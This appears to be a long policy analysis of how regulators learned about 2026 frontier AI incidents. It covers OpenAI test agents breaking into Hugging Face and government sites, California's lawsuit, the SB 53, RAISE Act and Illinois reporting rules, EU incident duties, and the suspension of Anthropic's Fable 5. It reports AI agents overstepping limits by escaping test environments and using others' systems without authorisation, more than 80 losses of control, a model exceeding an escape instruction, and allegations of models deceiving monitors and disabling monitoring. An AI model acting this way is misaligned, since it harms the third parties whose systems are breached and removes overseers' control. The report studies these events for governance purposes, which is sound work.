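| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Nothing |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack | An AI agent had attacked a company, but not whose agent it was |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own test | Nothing new |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role | The developer, the kind of test and one of the models |

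Some officials may have heard earlier. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED, which reported this statement, did not name the authorities or give dates.

According to the complaint Bonta filed against OpenAI in November, the company claims it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. A company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, so the effectiveness of a reporting duty depends on the developer's own monitoring.

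OpenAI's agents also got into DseWiki, a German website, and a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian case came before the attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's complaint dates OpenAI's access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, some as far back as April.

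Developers have often disclosed such cases weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. These delays could have deprived officials of a chance to act. If they had learned in June that OpenAI's agents were reaching government websites, they could have asked, before the agents attacked Hugging Face, how the company isolated its tests. But OpenAI itself may not have known about the Australian case in June.

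### Whether SB 53 required a report

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The statute defines four kinds of incident.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, modifies or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury | No, because nobody is known to have been hurt |
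| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, because the known damage is far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but without any known injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Possibly |

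KQED's account of SB 53 is probably too simple. It said the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. But the law's fourth category of reportable incident does not require anyone to have been harmed, and its exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking.

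An April experiment, which KQED also described, is a better example of what the exclusion covers. A researcher asked an early Mythos model from Anthropic to escape from a closed test environment and send a message. The model did so, then went further than the researcher had asked. Asking a model to escape could elicit deception by design, but the exclusion might still not cover what the model did beyond its instructions.

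OpenAI can argue more strongly that its agents did not deceive it, because a model can get past a technical barrier without misleading anyone. According to the Associated Press, Bonta alleges that OpenAI has built models that conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, but the allegation is about OpenAI's models in general. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face also hid their activity from OpenAI, the attack would fit the fourth category much better.

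The condition about catastrophic risk would be easier to meet. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human directed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. OpenAI would struggle to reconcile that statement with a claim that the attack revealed no increase in catastrophic risk.

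Whether OpenAI had to report the attack therefore depends mostly on evidence of deception in its own records. The company makes the first judgment, and it has a reason to read the definition narrowly, because filing a report in the fourth category means telling the state that its model has become more dangerous. If it wrongly decided not to report, it could be penalized, but only if the state found out about the deception another way.

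OpenAI's October disclosure that its internal agents could disable monitoring comes closer to the fourth category, but the ability alone does not qualify. An agent would have to disable monitoring through deception, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior.

The law's 24-hour deadline covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so it did not apply to the Hugging Face attack. Developers also don't have to send these urgent reports to Cal OES first. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, they must tell an authority suited to the incident, which could be the police.

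Even if the 15-day duty had applied, it would not have given the state an early warning. OpenAI connected the attack to its test on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after the company told the public.

### Whether anyone filed a report with Cal OES

No report to Cal OES about any of the 2026 break-ins is publicly known. OpenAI or Anthropic may have filed one without the public knowing, because these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Cal OES could also be among the authorities OpenAI says it contacted.

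Hugging Face could have reported the attack, since SB 53 opens the state's reporting channel to the public. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else, which lets it set aside unfounded complaints. However, Hugging Face knew about the attack before the developer did, so the first available report could have been one that Cal OES was not required to review.

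Cal OES's first annual report is due in January 2027. If the agency has reviewed no incidents, the public will know that it had not reviewed any developer's report on the break-ins. If it has reviewed several, the public may still not know which companies reported them, because the annual report will be anonymised.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as one in which a model directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

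The Code of Practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic signed, adds deadlines that run from when the company learns its model was involved.

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

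The code covers the Hugging Face attack more clearly than SB 53 does, because it names cyberattacks and does not require an injury. The code's five-day deadline would have given OpenAI until July 25 to send a first report. The Act's own definition is less certain to apply, though the attack might count as serious harm to property, or as a breach of data protection law if the agents took personal data. When KQED published its article, it was still unclear whether they had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners.

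Lawyers can also dispute whether the Act covers this kind of test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, so a developer could argue that a break-in during an internal test is exempt, however much harm it causes.

There are also good arguments against applying the exemption. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, so the exemption fits it less well than it fits the unreleased model. The Act also requires companies to notify the Commission about systemic-risk models still in training, which suggests that lawmakers did not mean to exempt everything before release. The exemption excludes testing "in real world conditions", but this is a weaker argument because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to reach real companies.

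The Commission heard about the incidents despite the dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed it before publishing their accounts, and OpenAI filed a report on DseWiki. Companies can report incidents without conceding that the Act requires it, and they have a reason to if they expect the Commission to interpret the Act broadly.

These reports seem to have influenced the questions the AI Office sent on November 6, since Virkkunen considered the reports incomplete. An incomplete report can be useful if its reader notices what is missing and can demand it. But the office had learned about some cases from the press, so it might have asked the same questions without any reports.

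### The states' investigations

In early August, 15 state attorneys general led by Brenna Bird of Iowa told OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the Hugging Face intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The letter helped keep a later investigation possible, because investigators cannot obtain records that a company has deleted. It came less than two weeks after the first deadline a cautious company might have set itself under the EU's code, and at about the time a report under SB 53 would have been due if the law had applied.

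The attorneys general probably relied on announcements from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and one appears to have misunderstood an important detail. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, but the attack came from an internal test. A short factual report from the developer could have prevented this mistake. The distinction matters because a state would respond differently to a dangerous product than to a badly isolated test.

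California's investigation was public by early September. Drecksler (2026), citing Politico, quoted Bonta as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", which suggests that officials had private contact with OpenAI. More than a dozen states had joined a separate investigation led by Alabama.

Bonta also had an unusual source of influence over OpenAI. In 2025 he allowed the company to restructure after it signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The agreement gave his office a reason, apart from SB 53, to monitor OpenAI's safety practices.

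California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times, although IBTimes UK dates it to October. The October date may be that of the announcement, since Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that he revealed the subpoena on a Thursday, around October 1. The FTC was also demanding documents from OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn.

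### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Reuters described it as the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. A central allegation is that OpenAI told his office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

IBTimes UK points out that these are cases OpenAI reported about itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. They may range from an agent that briefly exceeded its permissions to one that broke into a government website. The total cannot show how dangerous the typical case was or whether such cases were becoming more common.

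Bonta nevertheless used the total to argue that the Hugging Face attack was part of a pattern. He called it "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Repeated losses of control would give the state a stronger case for a court order that covers OpenAI's testing in general, whereas a judge might see little need to supervise future tests if the attack were an isolated accident.

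Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation by refusing to provide detailed information about every incident it knew of. According to the complaint, OpenAI's response to subpoenas included public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The Los Angeles Times reported that Bonta's office said OpenAI had left detailed questions unanswered and that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

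OpenAI rejects the charge of secrecy. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address the problem. It had published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a system for disclosing further cases. He said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue.

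Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can publish a great deal about one attack and still withhold details of dozens of others. A court could settle this by comparing the subpoenas with OpenAI's replies, but no court had ruled on the allegations when the state filed its case.

### What the state asked the court to do

The state claims under California's Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests and let its agents access other organisations' systems without authorisation. For its public nuisance claim, it must show that OpenAI's conduct affected a community or a considerable number of people. In the state's view, whatever society gains from unsafe testing is worth less than the damage it could do to companies, public bodies and people online.

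The California Attorney General's Office argued in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), its announcement of the lawsuit, that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This argument is economic as well as legal, because OpenAI benefits from testing powerful models quickly while companies such as Hugging Face bear some of the cost when a test goes wrong.

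The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, repay money lost because of them and give up profits from any misconduct. It also seeks civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the lawsuit, the maximum penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500), a trivial amount for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court counted every misled customer separately, but a court order on testing would probably affect OpenAI more than the penalties would.

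The case may also influence what developers tell governments. OpenAI complains that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, xAI and Chinese developers might have had such failures too. Bonta's office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI in September, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

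Companies have a reason to stay silent if disclosure leads to a lawsuit and silence does not. This is the best argument for mandatory reporting with a low threshold, since it would apply to companies that volunteer nothing. It is also an argument for giving prompt and honest reports some legal protection. That protection need not cover the incident itself. If it did, a company could escape responsibility for careless testing by reporting the results.

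OpenAI has promised to disclose more than SB 53 requires. In a framework for disclosing rogue behaviour, published on September 16, it said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. This would cover many incidents that hurt nobody. OpenAI can revise the framework at any time, but if it breaks its promise, it could face another claim that it misled the public.

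### Newsom's order and the November proposals

Separately from Bonta, Governor Newsom responded to the break-ins in September with an executive order that convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He also asked the group how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm, and told agencies to speed up work on the two new laws about AI auditors.

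The state published the resulting recommendations on November 18, two days after Bonta's lawsuit. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would make companies report a wider range of safety incidents and develop independently verified procedures for containing and shutting down their models. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and let it limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

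A duty to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's system would address the main weakness that the break-ins exposed in SB 53. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, the Australian case and Anthropic's three breaches, without any argument over whether they involved injury or deception. It would also give officials a dated record of each incident as it happened, instead of leaving them to reconstruct one by subpoena.

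The shutdown power would have been less useful in July. The attack was over before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, so the state could not have ordered the company to stop it. Officials could have used the power afterwards to block similar tests until OpenAI showed that it could isolate them. They could also have used it during the attack if OpenAI had monitored its agents closely enough to report the attack within hours.

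The Government Operations Agency consulted Cal OES and four outside experts when it prepared the recommendations. Cal OES could therefore have drawn on confidential incident reports in its advice. If so, SB 53 would have influenced later legislation, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

The recommendations still need legislation. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide how hard to push for them. State Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong but did not think the work was finished.

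A future federal system could also reduce what California learns. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate federal incident-reporting standards that are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, the state's own. A developer could then comply with the federal standards instead, even if those standards did not require it to inform California. The state can avoid this by not designating those standards or by arranging to receive copies of the federal reports.

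### Which sources moved officials

Hugging Face probably did the most to start the chain of events. OpenAI says it discovered its loss of control only because Hugging Face, the victim, told it about the attack. Without Hugging Face's security team, OpenAI might have taken much longer to notice, and the attorneys general would have had nothing to investigate in early August.

OpenAI's announcement on July 21 then gave them a company to question. The disclosure was voluntary, but Hugging Face had already made the attack public and was likely to keep looking for the culprit. OpenAI may therefore have had less choice about disclosing this attack than one that no outsider had seen.

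The state's investigation produced information that had not been public. OpenAI told Bonta's office about more than 80 losses of control, and the office featured that total prominently in its lawsuit. The subpoena may have contributed less than this suggests, since the state complains that OpenAI's answers to it were thin. OpenAI may instead have given the total in a letter or a meeting, under pressure from the investigation.

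Outside researchers revealed some cases that developers had not disclosed, but the effect of their findings on particular decisions is harder to trace. According to Drecksler, one review that OpenAI cooperated with found that the Hugging Face intrusion was wider than the company had first disclosed. That finding may have strengthened the case for a formal investigation, which became public at about the same time.

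California officials could have made all of their publicly known decisions without SB 53's incident-reporting duty. They could have learned of the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, and Bonta used older laws to investigate and sue.

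## New York's and Illinois's reporting laws

New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's SB 53 but tried to fix some of its weaknesses. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shortens the deadline for incident reports and creates an office that can write rules. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, adds yearly independent audits. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, so as of early December 2026 neither had required a company to report anything.

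Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then replaced the text with a version much closer to California's law, and she signed the new version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York and California now require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Illinois's law closely follows the two states' definitions and thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

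| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives them | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the attorney general |
| Independent audits of developers | Voluntary | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

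### Registration in New York

The registration duty applies to large frontier developers, which New York defines as California does, by training compute above 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million. Under the statute, as reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement and have paid their share of the office's costs. A company headquartered elsewhere must register if its model operates even partly in the state.

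The statement must give the company's names, its main address, its New York offices and three contacts for official questions. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. Companies renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model changes owner or the reported facts change materially.

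An official could use ownership and address details to decide whom to call in an emergency or to notice an investor who raises security concerns, but not to learn what a model can do. The statute also says the statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which may let the office ask for more, such as a list of the models a company is training. If it does, the register could become something like the training-run notifications that President Biden's order required.

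The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. Outsiders could compare the list with their own estimates of who trains the largest models and ask about any company that is missing. They cannot do this in California, which has no register.

A company that fails to file, or files false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, less than seven hours' revenue for the smallest company the duty covers. The attorney general can also seek the larger penalties when a company fails to send a required document. A state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that do not register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

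In September 2026, New York announced that registration would begin in November. The online portal was open by late November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, and the department has told companies to register by January 1. The legal duty starts on that date, so a company that had not registered by early December had not broken the law.

### An office that can write rules

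Registrations, incident reports and internal-use summaries go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services. Hochul describes DIGIT as a central body for digital safety that will begin with frontier AI (New York Governor's Office, *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*). Its first full-time hire, announced on September 21, was Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Department staff with experience in AI and cybersecurity were already working on the law, and more full-time staff were due to follow (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*).

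The state budget set aside $10.4 million to implement the law, according to the Ukrainian news site Finance.ua. The department will charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. If ten companies split the $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million. These fees may protect the office from budget cuts, but they also make it financially dependent on the companies it oversees.

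A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT by independently evaluating advanced AI systems and helping to review companies' frameworks. The centre's backing includes $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. On November 17, Attorney General Letitia James, who can sue over violations, announced an AI enforcement unit.

The office's most important advantage over Cal OES is its power to make rules. The amendments, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, let it consider additional reporting requirements, such as information after an incident. A rule could therefore require companies to submit the test results behind their quarterly summaries, which neither state's statute requires. In California, officials who find a gap in the reports have to recommend a change and wait for the legislature to act.

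This power is meant to fix the first step between a fact and a decision, which is whether the reporting duty covers the fact. It may also help with the next steps, because permanent staff can learn what a good report looks like and demand better ones. How far the office can go is uncertain. For example, it might require companies to report every break-in by an AI agent, but a company could object that legislators deliberately limited incident reporting to four serious categories.

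New York also makes it easier for reports to reach someone with the authority to act. DIGIT may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the attorney general. California's law expressly allows sharing only of incident reports and employees' reports. New York's law also requires DIGIT's agreement before a company can submit summaries on a schedule other than quarterly, whereas under California's law the company only has to give notice of a reasonable schedule.

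The summaries may still arrive late. The department's guidance gives companies until 30 days after the end of each quarter to submit them, according to the National Law Review, so an assessment finished on January 2, 2027 might not reach the office until April 30. Neither the office nor the attorney general can stop a release under the RAISE Act, so if a summary alarmed them, they would have to act under another law or rely on persuasion.

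Outsiders will have little evidence for judging the office at first. Its annual reports begin in 2028 and may recommend changes to the law, but the information they contain about incidents will be anonymised and combined. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, but any new rules would be public and would give some indication of what officials had found missing.

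### The 72-hour deadline

New York's reporting period starts when a company determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or earlier if it learns enough to reasonably believe one has. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is the same as California's.

The shorter deadline is meant to get facts to officials while they can still act on them, for example by warning other potential victims. Early notice matters most when an attack is continuing or a company plans to repeat the test that caused it, and less when the incident is over and already public.

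Even New York's deadline might not have helped in the Hugging Face case. If the law had applied from the day OpenAI traced the attack to its own test, the company would have had to report by July 23, 2026, two days after it disclosed its role publicly. The deadline would have been more useful if the reasonable-belief rule had applied to the earlier warning signs that California accuses OpenAI of missing.

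New York uses the same four categories of incident as California. An attack that injured nobody would count only if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. A shorter reporting deadline has no effect on incidents outside these categories.

A report written within three days may also contain mistakes. Companies may amend it when they learn more, but the law does not require them to. DIGIT could use its rule-making power to require a follow-up. Until companies have filed under the law, nobody can know whether the deadline will produce useful warnings or hurried reports containing only the legal minimum. The shorter deadline also has little point unless someone at the office can respond within hours or days, and it is not yet known whether anyone will be able to.

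All frontier developers must report incidents, including those with revenue below $500 million, but the clause that lets the attorney general seek penalties covers only large developers.

### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Each large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. The audit covers the law's requirements for frontier AI frameworks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later (Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026)).

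According to Carahsoft, a supplier of government technology, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The public will therefore see more of an audit than of an internal-use summary.

Audits are meant to make companies' reports more trustworthy. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes them as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. A company describing its own conduct has an interest in sounding compliant and may not have looked hard for failures. An auditor can compare the company's framework with test records, approvals and interviews, and has less reason to hide a violation.

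Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of developers have broken their frameworks. All the compliant developers say they complied, and so do 80% of the others. A developer's claim to have complied lowers the probability of a violation from 20% to only about 17%. Now suppose an auditor detects 60% of violations and wrongly finds one at 5% of compliant developers. A clean audit lowers the probability to below 10%, and an audit that finds a violation raises it to 75%. An official choosing which developer to investigate would learn much more from the audits than from the developers' claims.

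Audits are mainly useful for checking companies' reassuring statements. When a company admits that it broke its own rules, officials can usually believe it without an audit, because few companies would confess to a violation they had not committed.

However, an auditor who checks compliance does not necessarily check whether a model is safe. A company with a vague framework could pass easily, even with an honest auditor. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so even an auditor with no other financial interest has a reason to be lenient if they want to be hired again. Because audits are annual, officials may learn of a violation months after the company released the model.

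The quality of the audits will also depend on a profession that hardly exists yet. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculates that the delay until 2028 leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise. It also notes that advocates had pushed for audits in California and New York, but neither law ended up requiring them. California's new register of AI auditors could help Illinois developers find candidates. The first test will be whether auditors report violations that the companies had not disclosed, and whether Illinois's attorney general acts on them.

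New York's proposed "RAISE Act 2.0" would also require independent audits licensed by the state, give regulators more authority over model development and possibly limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

### Three sets of reports

Critics object that each new state law adds paperwork for companies without giving governments more information. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine American innovation. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the amendments brought New York's law closer to California's but calls other provisions "a marked departure".

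Supporters reply that compatible laws let one document serve every state. In the New York Governor's Office's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul said the law creates a "unified benchmark" with California. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a way to reduce the patchwork of state laws, and DLA Piper (2026) sees a de facto national standard emerging.

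The supporters are mostly right about the public documents. A company can put one framework on its website, and New York accepts a transparency report that is part of a larger document, such as the model cards developers already publish. The extra cost is small, but the documents give New York and Illinois only information that California already required companies to publish.

Confidential reports involve more duplication, because companies must send them to several agencies and track different deadlines. A company could write one incident report within 72 hours and send it to all three states, so California would get its copy 12 days before its deadline. Sending the same facts to more agencies can be useful. If each state acted on one report in four, independently of the others, at least one would act on 58% of reports. But the states might well make the same mistakes, or each might assume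 that another was handling the problem. Hackers would also have more places to look for sensitive information if three states held confidential reports.

The critics' argument is weakest against features unique to one state. Nobody else will produce the Illinois audit, and officials in California and New York can read the published version instead of asking for their own. New York's rules could also produce new information, but each additional requirement would make its law less compatible with the others, so New York may have to choose between keeping its filings consistent with other states' and correcting the template's faults.

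Because the three laws are uniform, they also share those faults. If a break-in falls outside their shared definition of a critical safety incident, a company may have no duty to report it in any of the three states. The lawmakers who wrote the laws, Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, responded to the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 by asking AI companies to negotiate a safety pact that third parties would verify. They expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

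### Federal attempts to override the laws

Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, as Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted. The order announced an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so overriding one would require a court ruling or an act of Congress, such as the original version of the FRONTIER Act.

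Both states have also planned for federal rules that would replace parts of their own. DIGIT may designate federal incident-reporting standards that are at least substantially equivalent to New York's, and companies can then follow those instead. They must still send New York a copy of each report when they send it to federal authorities. California's equivalent provision has no such requirement, so New York would be more likely to keep receiving information.

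Illinois goes further and must designate equivalent federal requirements for incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Companies could then meet the state's audit requirement by complying with a federal one. Illinois officials would have to judge whether the federal audits were as strict, possibly before seeing the results of any audit under their own law.

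## What governments learned from testing and private briefings

No American or European reporting duty is publicly known to have delayed a model's release. In June 2026, however, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and officials persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. The officials relied on tests, briefings, a customer list and a phone call from Amazon, none of which a reporting duty required.

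### How the testing agreements work

Two government institutes test frontier models under agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of NIST, in the US Commerce Department. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the department run by the technology secretary, Liz Kendall. The law firm Burges Salmon describes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work with both institutes as voluntary.

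CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some officials therefore knew about models the public had never seen, the kind of knowledge Kwon and Casper say regulators usually lack.

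Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so its testers can measure what a model can do as well as what it refuses to do. The AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI gave it non-public tools and details of their safeguards. Testers who know how a safeguard works can look for its weak points instead of guessing.

Government agencies can share findings without publishing them. Staff from other agencies may join CAISI's evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. NIST did not specify in its announcement what CAISI may publish. AISI is part of a ministry, which makes it easier to brief a minister, and Kendall has discussed some of AISI's results in public.

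President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to certain models. Access could last up to 30 days before a developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have advanced enough hacking capabilities to qualify. Because the order calls for classified tests and nondisclosure terms, a test result could change a decision without the public learning of it.

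### The UK's test of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a model called Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, saying its hacking abilities were too powerful for a broad release. Kendall told reporters that AISI evaluated Mythos that spring and showed it could exploit security weaknesses (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*). Exploiting weaknesses is a more worrying ability than finding them, since defenders also need to find weaknesses to repair them.

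Anthropic had already said much the same about its own model. But a company may exaggerate its model's power to attract customers, or play down its dangers to avoid regulation. AISI was not selling the model, so a minister who doubted Anthropic's claim had better reason to believe the institute. AISI can also run the same test on several companies' models, including versions that competitors cannot obtain. A minister could learn from the results whether one model is unusually dangerous or the whole industry has reached the same level.

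The evaluation's effect on British decisions is unclear. Kendall said it had made other countries interested in working with AISI, and that the UK would publish advice in July on evaluating models. She did not describe any British decision about Mythos.

### A customer list and limits on foreign access

American officials influenced early decisions about who could use Mythos. Anthropic first gave it to 12 partners whose systems support critical infrastructure, then consulted US security agencies before adding about 40 software companies. It later gave the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved the list. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more.

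One addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, apparently the same one, and that Anthropic quickly did so.

This may be the clearest case of company-supplied information changing a government decision about a frontier model. Officials presumably combined the name with their own intelligence about the company, and they would have had no reason to make the request without knowing it was a customer. However, the account relies on unnamed sources, who do not establish that officials first learned of the company from Anthropic's list.

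The decisive fact was a customer's name, which is easy to request on a form. Biden's proposed rules for cloud providers would have collected similar information about foreign customers that trained large models, but not about customers that only used a finished model like Mythos.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. The public received Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against helping hackers, and a small group of partners received Mythos 5, which had fewer. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the release, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had also told officials about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's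 Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found what they considered a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

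The next day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The licence had to come from BIS, the agency that would have received quarterly reports on training runs under Biden's proposed rule. BIS therefore had a way to restrict a model but no reporting system from which to learn when to do so. Its power under export law to restrict a model that customers use online is disputed. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

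The connection between Amazon's warning and the order is well documented. According to Fortune (2026), White House adviser David Sacks said the administration acted after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic also attributed the order to the reported jailbreak, although Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. However, the NSA had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch, so Amazon's warning may have settled an existing argument.

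It is much less clear that the warning justified the order. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, said the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon had also obtained code showing how to exploit one of them, and Anthropic names eight other models that could produce the same demonstration.

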